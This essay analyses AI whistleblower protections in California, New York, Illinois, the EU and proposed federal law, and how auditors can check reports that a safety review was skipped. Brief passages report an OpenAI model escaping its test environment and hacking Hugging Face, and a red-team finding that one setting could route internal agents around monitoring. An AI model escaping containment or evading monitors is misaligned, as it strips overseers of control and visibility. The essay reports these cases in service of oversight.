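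SB 53 forbids developers of the largest AI models from retaliating against "covered employees", meaning staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

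SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise the law for protecting safety disclosures only above that threshold. The criticism is fair for warnings about danger, but SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has violated the law itself. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Skipping a test that the framework requires therefore breaks the law even if the model was harmless, and our evaluator's report should qualify for protection.

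Whether skipping a test breaches the company's framework depends on the framework's wording. If it says that the company "may consider" the test, there may be no breach to report, although the evaluator needs only reasonable cause to believe that there was one. A company could therefore weaken its employees' protection by making its framework vaguer. The evaluator would also have to know whether the model was trained with enough computing power to fall under the law, and many people on a safety team could not say this with confidence.

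Launch managers and ordinary engineers may not count as covered employees under SB 53. But California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of state or federal law, whether to the government or to someone in authority at the company. Because SB 53 makes following the framework a legal duty, the older law should also protect launch managers and engineers who report a breach of the framework.

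Neither law helps much if the evaluator goes to a journalist. SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out independent evaluators such as METR, so telling one about a skipped test is riskier than telling the attorney general. Its protections cover employees, so outside testers have to rely on their contracts.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and the company's response, which should help people who would otherwise never hear back. The reports and responses go to the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, except to anyone accused in the report. This is an improvement on a channel where reports go no further than the accused executive's own staff, but the accused's close colleagues can still read the report.

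If an evaluator sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden would matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's three safety researchers, where employer and employee give different reasons for the dismissal. A court can also order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

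From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures on reports from covered employees. This will give outsiders some official count of AI safety tips, but a low number, like a hotline that gets few calls, could mean either that there are few problems or that problems are going unreported.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish and implement safety frameworks. An early version included a whistleblower section, but legislators removed it, so staff in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law. That unusually broad law covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of either a breach of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Once the RAISE Act applies, our evaluator could probably report the skipped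 test as a breach of law. Until then, they would have to argue that skipping it was dangerous in itself.

New York's law generally requires people to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. There are exceptions, such as when they reasonably believe that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. An evaluator who suspects the chief executive may well qualify for an exception, but they would risk their job if they were wrong.

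Illinois is similar. Its general Whistleblower Act, broadened in January 2025, protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger. From the start of 2027, SB 315, the state's new frontier AI law, will add legal duties that a developer could breach. The law may also make some tips less necessary. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

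In Europe, people can report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and staff can send follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is. Until 2 August 2026, people who used it to report a breach of the EU's AI Act had no specific protection against retaliation unless the matter also fell under another area of EU law. Since then, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act.

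The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. It also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and assess serious risks, so our evaluator's report could qualify even if no harm had occurred. Someone who works in San Francisco under an American contract can use the reporting tool, but probably couldn't get their job back through a European court. The protection is more useful to staff in Dublin or Paris, who may have had no part in the review.

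### The federal proposals

In May 2025, Grassley and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a national bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The Senate sent it to its health, education and labour committee, and the House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee. Bill Sponsor's legislative tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, showed no votes on the House version by January 2026.

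Supporters then tried other routes. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The same month, a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included a section against retaliation. In *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Baeza Garcia (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft in July, which proposes audits and transparency reports. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

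The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. Bullock and Arnold add that it covers security weaknesses that could let foreign countries or criminals steal a model. Contracts, including exit agreements like OpenAI's old ones, could not waive these rights. The act would also stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

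Sayidali and colleagues call this approach considerably broader than California's, which is true for warnings about danger. They give the example of an employee who foresees that a model might break out of its test environment, as an OpenAI model did before hacking Hugging Face, and warns a government agency. That danger might be substantial and specific without threatening 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

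The federal bill may be weaker than SB 53, though, when a skipped test did no harm. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out employees who report breaches of state AI law, as the evaluator in this example would. The evaluator would have to show they reasonably believed that skipping the test was a failure to deal with a substantial danger. That's plausible for a bioweapons test on a very capable model. It would be much harder for a repeat test on a small upgrade, although the company would have bypassed its review in both cases.

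Gitau and colleagues also worry about evaluators whom companies hire as contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say the version in the defence bill would cover contractors.

A federal law could also remove some protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would override state AI laws for three years. If it overrode California's requirement that AI developers follow their published frameworks without creating an equivalent, staff there could no longer argue that skipping a test required by the framework breaks the law.

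The table applies each law to the same report: the developer skipped a test that its framework required, and no harm followed.

| Law | Is the report protected? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the framework clearly required the test | Covers only staff who work on serious risks |
| California's general whistleblower law | Probably, for any employee | Needs a reasonable belief that the company broke a law |
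| New York's labour law | Probably, once the RAISE Act applies in January 2027 | Staff must usually try to tell the employer first |
| Illinois's Whistleblower Act | Probably, if SB 315 makes the test a legal duty | The duty starts only in 2027 |
| Federal securities laws | Only if the company misled investors about its testing | The evaluator may not know what investors heard |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably, since August 2026 | Little use to staff employed in the United States |
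| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Uncertain | Must involve a substantial and specific danger |

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's reward scheme, cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An evaluator who reports inside the company first could lose their job before qualifying for that protection. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect people who report securities fraud internally, but mainly at listed companies.

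### The case for broader protection and the objections

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* argues for a federal law because staff often see a problem long before the government does, and the government has few other ways to find out. Even in securities trading, which regulators have supervised closely for decades, the SEC paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers between 2012 and mid-2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, names testing before release as one of the areas where the public lacks information. It argues that clear whistleblower protections can reveal more than developers choose to disclose.

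Sayidali and colleagues add that American whistleblower laws usually come too late. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies are already known to have contracts that can keep staff quiet, so legislators could act before a disaster this time.

Bullock and Arnold think the cost would be small, because a company complies simply by not punishing people. They note that even some commentators wary of AI regulation welcomed SB 53's protections. They are mostly right but somewhat optimistic, because employers also have to defend lawsuits, including from people they dismissed for good reasons. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a safety report first and then claim retaliation, and the demanding standard of proof SB 53 sets for employers would make that claim expensive to fight. Companies that keep ordinary records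 of performance problems should be able to defend themselves, and the expense is unlikely to be a serious burden for firms of this size.

A stronger objection is that reports could expose confidential information, which also worried critics of the right-to-warn letter. The federal bill addresses this by protecting only reports made to officials or inside the company. That seems a reasonable compromise if the officials can keep secrets and are willing to act. If they don't act, the bill doesn't protect an employee who then goes to the press.

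The SEC's whistleblower programme has continued to work despite false or useless reports. Two people submitted over 40% of its tips in 2025, and the SEC barred five others from the programme for repeatedly making frivolous claims for rewards. An AI regulator would receive far fewer reports, since only a few thousand people work on safety at the large developers, but it would need technical staff to understand them. Sincere mistakes would probably be a bigger problem than lies, and a rule that protects people who reasonably believe what they report has to protect some who are mistaken.

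Rewards might bring in more reports, but SEC-style rewards would work poorly for safety reviews. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, and the SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed that amount. If California shared its fines at the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would get $100,000 to $300,000 from the largest fine. An evaluator with $1 million in unvested equity would break even if the risk of being fired were 10% to 30%, before counting lost salary and the years the reward might take to arrive.

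## Testing whether a reported bypass happened

Whistleblower laws can protect someone who reports a skipped review, but somebody still has to check whether the report is true. At a company with an internal audit unit, an auditor would be a natural person to do this, and might start from a hotline report, an exit statement or a remark in an interview.

Financial auditors already have detailed rules for this kind of work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) revised its fraud standard in July 2025 after criticism of how auditors look for fraud. The revised standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2025), applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It covers only audits of company accounts, so no AI developer has to follow it when checking a safety review. But many of its rules are still relevant, because in both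 cases the auditor may face managers who can influence the records.

### What the auditing standard requires

The revised standard requires auditors to learn how a company's whistleblower programme works and how managers and the board handle the allegations it receives. This requirement is new, according to a fact sheet from IAASB (2025). Auditors must also ask the board whether it knows of any suspected fraud, including from tips. They may read the programme's files to look for allegations that nobody is investigating.

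An allegation that reaches the auditor counts as suspected fraud, whether it came from inside or outside the company. The auditor then has to understand the matter and judge whether the company's investigation was good enough. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor must also decide whether to do more tests. An auditor of safety reviews could adopt the same principle and check allegations without first requiring anyone to show that they are probably true.

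The IAASB also requires auditors to treat management override as a risk at every company, however honest the managers seem. Questioning managers is unlikely to expose their own fraud, so its standard suggests also asking people such as in-house lawyers, staff who process unusual transactions and whoever handles allegations. At an AI developer, the equivalents would include evaluators, launch managers and the people who read hotline reports.

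### From a complaint to a finding

Suppose an evaluator leaves an AI developer and writes that the company "shipped the spring model before we knew what it could do". This could mean that the tests never ran, that they ran badly or that the model surprised everyone later. The auditor first has to turn the statement into a claim that records could disprove, by naming the review, the release, the date and the required approver.

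If the evaluator is willing to talk, the auditor might end up with a claim like this: "The company released version 3.2 to customers on 14 May. Its framework required biological tests on that version and the chief executive's approval first. The tests were still running on 14 May." If the evaluator won't talk, the auditor may have to write down several possible versions of the claim and check each one. Each part of the claim could have an innocent explanation.

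| Part of the claim | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The framework required these tests | The version of the framework in force in May | An earlier report already covered the risks |
| Customers received the model on 14 May | Deployment logs | Only the test team had access that day |
| The tests had not finished | Logs of the test runs | The last tests ran on another system |
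| Nobody entitled to approve had done so | Approval records and the advisory group's minutes | The chief executive had named a deputy |

The auditor should have the records copied before interviewing anyone, because interviews reveal that an investigation has begun. Someone who doesn't report to the accused should make the copies, which should include messages and calendars as well as formal files.

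People can tamper even with automatic logs. The IAASB warns that managers may exploit weak controls over event logs, for instance by using shared accounts that hide who did what. Investigators can check for tampering by comparing records from systems that different people manage. If the test log shows a three-day run but the computing bill shows no use of the machines, at least one of the records is wrong.

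Outside testers may also have useful records. When financial auditors ask a bank or customer to confirm a fact, they must control the request themselves and consider what it means if managers refuse to allow it. The auditor of a safety review could similarly write directly to the outside testers and ask which version they tested and when their access ended.

Next, the auditor puts the events in order. If the chief executive approved the model on 13 May, customers received it on 14 May and the tests finished on 16 May, the model had approval but was released before the review was complete. If the approval is dated 13 May but someone created the entry on 20 May, the auditor needs to find out why. The auditor also needs to check the version, and a digital fingerprint of the model's files can show whether customers received the model the testers examined.

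A recorded exception may also cover a missing test. The auditor should ask who had the power to grant it, what reason they gave and whether they granted it before the release. If an executive says the lawyers agreed, the auditor has to ask the lawyers too, as Murati did over GPT-4 Turbo.

Interviews work best one at a time, so witnesses can't adjust their accounts to match. The auditor can begin with people who have little at stake and interview the accused only after the records are secured. Each witness should explain what they saw, what they only heard and who told them. Under the revised standard, auditors must investigate conflicting answers. For example, a launch manager may say the tests finished on Monday while an evaluator says they were still running on Wednesday. They may mean different tests, which the logs could confirm.

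The investigation can also expose the source. If the auditor requests the file for a single launch the day after a complaint, the team may guess who complained. It is safer to request the files for ten launches, including the one in question, and to ask everyone in the same role the same questions. The auditor should also avoid repeating any distinctive phrase from the tip. The IAASB requires an element of unpredictability in audit tests, such as unannounced visits. If staff are used to surprise checks, another one won't point to a whistleblower.

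The auditor also has to decide whom to tell. The IAASB advises raising a suspected fraud with managers at least one level above the people who seem to be involved. Nobody in management is above the chief executive, so a report about the chief executive should go straight to a board committee of directors from outside management. Financial auditors who suspect management of fraud have to tell the board and discuss with it what further work the audit needs.

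The auditor's conclusion should describe what happened before labeling it. "The company released version 3.2 two days before the required tests finished, and nobody recorded an exception" is a finding of a bypass. It becomes a finding of management override if the evidence shows that an executive ordered the release. If the logs have disappeared, the auditor may have to conclude that they couldn't establish whether the tests finished. The board shouldn't read this as "no breach", and it may need to ask who was responsible for keeping the logs.

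If the auditor finds an override, they may need to re-examine earlier evidence. Financial auditors who discover a fraud have to reconsider what managers told them before, and the IAASB notes that a fraud is unlikely to be an isolated event. An executive who released one model without its review may have done the same with others.

### How much a statement should count

Before looking at any records, the auditor has only the statement. Its value depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable such a statement is after a bypass than after a proper review. The rule for combining it with what the auditor already believed is:

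posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that a bypass happened divided by the chance that it didn't. "Prior" means before taking the statement into account, and "posterior" means afterwards.

The figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them at AI developers. Suppose one launch in ten bypasses its review, which gives prior odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that someone makes a specific, first-hand claim of a bypass after 30% of bypasses and, through error or malice, after 2% of proper reviews. The likelihood ratio is 30/2 = 15, so the posterior odds of a bypass are 15 to 9, or a probability of about 63%.

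| What the auditor hears | Share of bypasses | Share of proper reviews | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a bypass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific, first-hand claim | 30% | 2% | 15 | 63% |
| A general complaint about culture | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| No specific claim | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 7% |

A complaint about culture is weak evidence of a bypass, because people also make such complaints at companies that finish all their reviews. The lack of a specific claim does little to rule out a bypass, because in this example 70% of bypasses produce no such claim.

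The result for the specific claim depends heavily on how often people make false ones. If such claims followed 5% of proper reviews instead of 2%, the probability of a bypass would fall from 63% to 40%. If the false-claim rate stayed at 2% but only 2% of the company's launches bypassed review, the probability would be about 23%.

The substantiation rates in hotline surveys can't supply the missing figures, because they are more like the 63% than the 30% or the 2%. An auditor could eventually make rough estimates of them by recording every claim and what the logs showed, including for launches that nobody complained about.

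The auditor can use the same rule for the records. Suppose the log has no record of a completed test after 80% of bypasses and, because of technical faults, after 5% of proper reviews. A missing record would then raise the 63% to about 96%. A record of a completed test would lower it to about 26%, which is still above the original 10% because the test may have used the wrong version or someone may have altered the log. These figures assume that the log and the claim are independent evidence. If the evaluator complained only because they had seen the same faulty log, the missing record adds almost nothing.

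A 63% probability of a bypass is enough to investigate but not to conclude that one happened. How much certainty the auditor needs before taking a step depends on how much time and money it takes. Reading the logs for one launch might take a day, so even a 14% chance of a bypass could justify it. The board would probably want stronger evidence before hiring a law firm to question the chief executive.

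### Why silence is not assurance

Suppose that n people know about a bypass, each has the same chance p of reporting it, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them speaks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each witness independently has a 5% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is 64% with 20 witnesses but only 14% with three. A company therefore seems to have a fairly good chance of hearing about a bypass that many people witnessed, even if each is very unlikely to speak.

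However, people at the same company rarely decide independently. They have similar contracts and have seen what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that at half of companies staff feel safe and each witness has a 10% chance of speaking, while at the other half a recent dismissal has frightened everyone into silence. The average chance per witness is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 people speaks falls from 64% to 44%. Adding more witnesses can't raise it above 50%, because nobody will speak at the companies where staff are frightened.

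The last column of the next table shows how much silence should reassure someone who started with a 10% estimate, assuming nobody makes a false claim after a proper review.

| Who knows | Chance that somebody speaks | Chance of a bypass if everyone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people who decide independently | 64% | 4% |
| 20 people with a shared fear | 44% | 6% |
| 3 people who decide independently | 14% | 9% |

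Overrides involving only a few people are the hardest to detect. If the chief executive, a lawyer and a launch manager agree to release a model early, each of them took part in the decision and would be easy to identify as the source. Each person's chance of speaking is probably well below 5%. If it is 1%, the chance that at least one of them speaks is about 3%.

A board shouldn't treat "no safety reports this quarter" as assurance that no safety review was bypassed. It would learn more if the auditor also told it how many launches someone had checked against the logs.

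### Repeated, mistaken and false reports

Two independent first-hand claims about the same bypass are much more convincing than one. With the invented figures, they would raise the probability that it happened from 10% to about 96%. But if the second person only heard about it from the first, the probability should stay close to the 63% that one first-hand claim gives.

Asking each source how they know can reveal whether their accounts are independent. Several people have described Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, for example, but some of them may have heard about it from the same colleagues. News coverage makes this problem worse because ten articles can rest on one anonymous interview. The auditor should trace each account back as far as possible and count only the people who saw something themselves.

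Wrong reports are probably more often honest mistakes than lies. An evaluator may not know that another team finished the tests, or that the rules allowed an exception. The auditor should thank the evaluator for the report and can explain the mistake if confidentiality allows. Punishing honest mistakes would discourage later reports, which may be correct.

Someone could also invent a report to hurt a rival or delay a launch, so the auditor should ask for details that the logs could disprove. If a wrongly accused person knew about the investigation, the auditor should tell them that it cleared them.

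A series of false reports can also make a company careless. IAASB gives the example of managers who dropped a disgruntled former employee's allegations because the company had already investigated similar ones and found them without merit. That is reasonable if the new allegations concern the same events. But a false report of a skipped review in March is no reason to drop a September report about a different launch, which has its own logs.

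### Using tips to choose what to audit

An auditor should investigate a tip in addition to running the tests already planned. Suppose a company makes 40 launches a year and the auditor plans to check ten at random. If a tip concerns a launch outside the sample, the auditor should add it as an eleventh. Replacing one of the ten would make it harder to find bypasses that nobody reports.

If the auditor checks three launches because of tips and confirms two bypasses, this doesn't mean that two-thirds of all launches bypassed review, since people had pointed to those three. Only the random sample gives a fair estimate for the rest, and that estimate is rough. If four of the 40 launches had bypassed review, a random sample of ten would miss all four about 30% of the time.

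With automatic logs, the auditor may not need a sample for the simplest check. A program could compare every deployment with the list of approvals and flag any model that reached users before it was approved. The list of deployments should come from the computers that run the models, because the official launch schedule may be incomplete. Financial auditors likewise must obtain evidence that they have the full set of accounting entries before they test a selection of them.

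Such a check is the best way to catch the override that only three people know about, because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting it. It would miss a review that finished on time but used weak tests. A person who knows the work may be the only one to notice that, so tips and routine checks are both useful.

Even vague statements can help the auditor choose which launches to check. A former employee's complaint about constant rushing in the spring, for example, is a reason to check more spring launches. An unexplained departure can be useful too. The IAASB lists a finance chief's sudden, unexplained resignation among the events that may justify another discussion within the audit team. The unexpected departure of a head of safety testing could prompt the same discussion.

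### Internal audit as a recipient of tips

Schuett argues that staff could trust internal auditors more than other units because the auditors are independent of management. They also work for the company, so a whistleblower could show them sensitive details without disclosing them to outsiders. The auditors could take the case to the board and advise the whistleblower on how to protect themselves. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical role for internal audit.

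Internal auditors would also be well placed to check the tip. Schuett suggests they verify compliance with the safety framework by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. Auditors who already do this would know where the logs are and who approves what. In California, SB 53 would probably protect an evaluator who reported to the auditors.

The arrangement has weaknesses besides the risk that senior managers capture the auditors. According to Schuett, few candidates know both auditing and AI. A tip may also embarrass the auditors. If they told the board in June that the review process worked well, a report in July that someone skipped a review in May would suggest they had missed it. Reports about a launch the auditors have already checked should therefore also go to the board committee.

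A developer without an internal audit unit could give the job to a board member from outside management, but would then have to hire somebody to examine the logs.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work within an AI company could also receive reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. This could include interviews, internal messages, records of release decisions and board minutes. The paper's recommendations concentrate on how companies monitor, restrict and align the AI they use internally, but the same access could help confirm a report of a skipped safety review.

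Such evaluators may hear about problems even if nobody makes a formal report. Charnock and colleagues list among the challenges for developers that staff may reveal concerns they haven't raised with management, but this helps anyone trying to detect a bypass. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see. This seems a real possibility at OpenAI, since Korbak said the company had fired him over how he communicated with METR.

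In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. They found that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring, and that a bug had left some agents' work unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. These were technical faults, not skipped reviews, but they show that a control can be officially in place and still miss part of what it should cover.

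The investigation of the Hugging Face hack by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, shows how limited investigators' access can be. The evaluators spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, having planned two. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000. Checking whether one review finished before one release should be far easier if the company hands over the logs.

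Anthropic has since made a longer commitment, described in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The company says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees and verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. Verifying this comes close to checking for bypassed reviews. Anthropic also admits that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

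Evaluators who depend on a company for payment may soften their findings. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. Accenture's expertise may be valuable, but staff with a complaint about Anthropic's leaders might prefer to take it to a nonprofit.

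In October, Anthropic began giving a team of six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

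OpenAI has had more control over what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigation of the Hugging Face hack beyond an agreed description of the work. If a report published on such terms doesn't mention a skipped review, readers can't take that as evidence that the evaluators found none. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other assessors in November were a further step towards regular outside scrutiny.

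Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators would state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Under such a rule, an evaluator should be able to publish that a company released a model before a required test had finished, because this doesn't reveal how the model works or help anyone misuse it. A company might still call its launch schedule commercially sensitive, so its agreement with the evaluator should settle in advance whether that information can be removed.

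Evaluators can also act on a finding without publishing it. The researchers propose that evaluators first tell a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. If that employee took part in the bypass, the evaluators should go to the board immediately. METR's public report on its first assessment at Anthropic described no formal procedure for cases where the company refused to fix a problem.

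Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, so testing the finished model isn't enough. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still convincing for skipped reviews, because a model can behave perfectly in an outside test even if the company never completed its own review.

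For now, embedded evaluators seem better suited to checking tips than to receiving them. Their agreements with the company may not let them promise confidentiality to a source, and SB 53 doesn't cover reports to them. An employee could tell internal audit or the board first, and the board could then ask the evaluators to examine the logs. If the board is the problem, it would be safer to report first to a regulator than to an evaluator. The evaluators may also need protection, and Charnock and colleagues want evaluators' contracts to preserve their right to report serious wrongdoing to the authorities.
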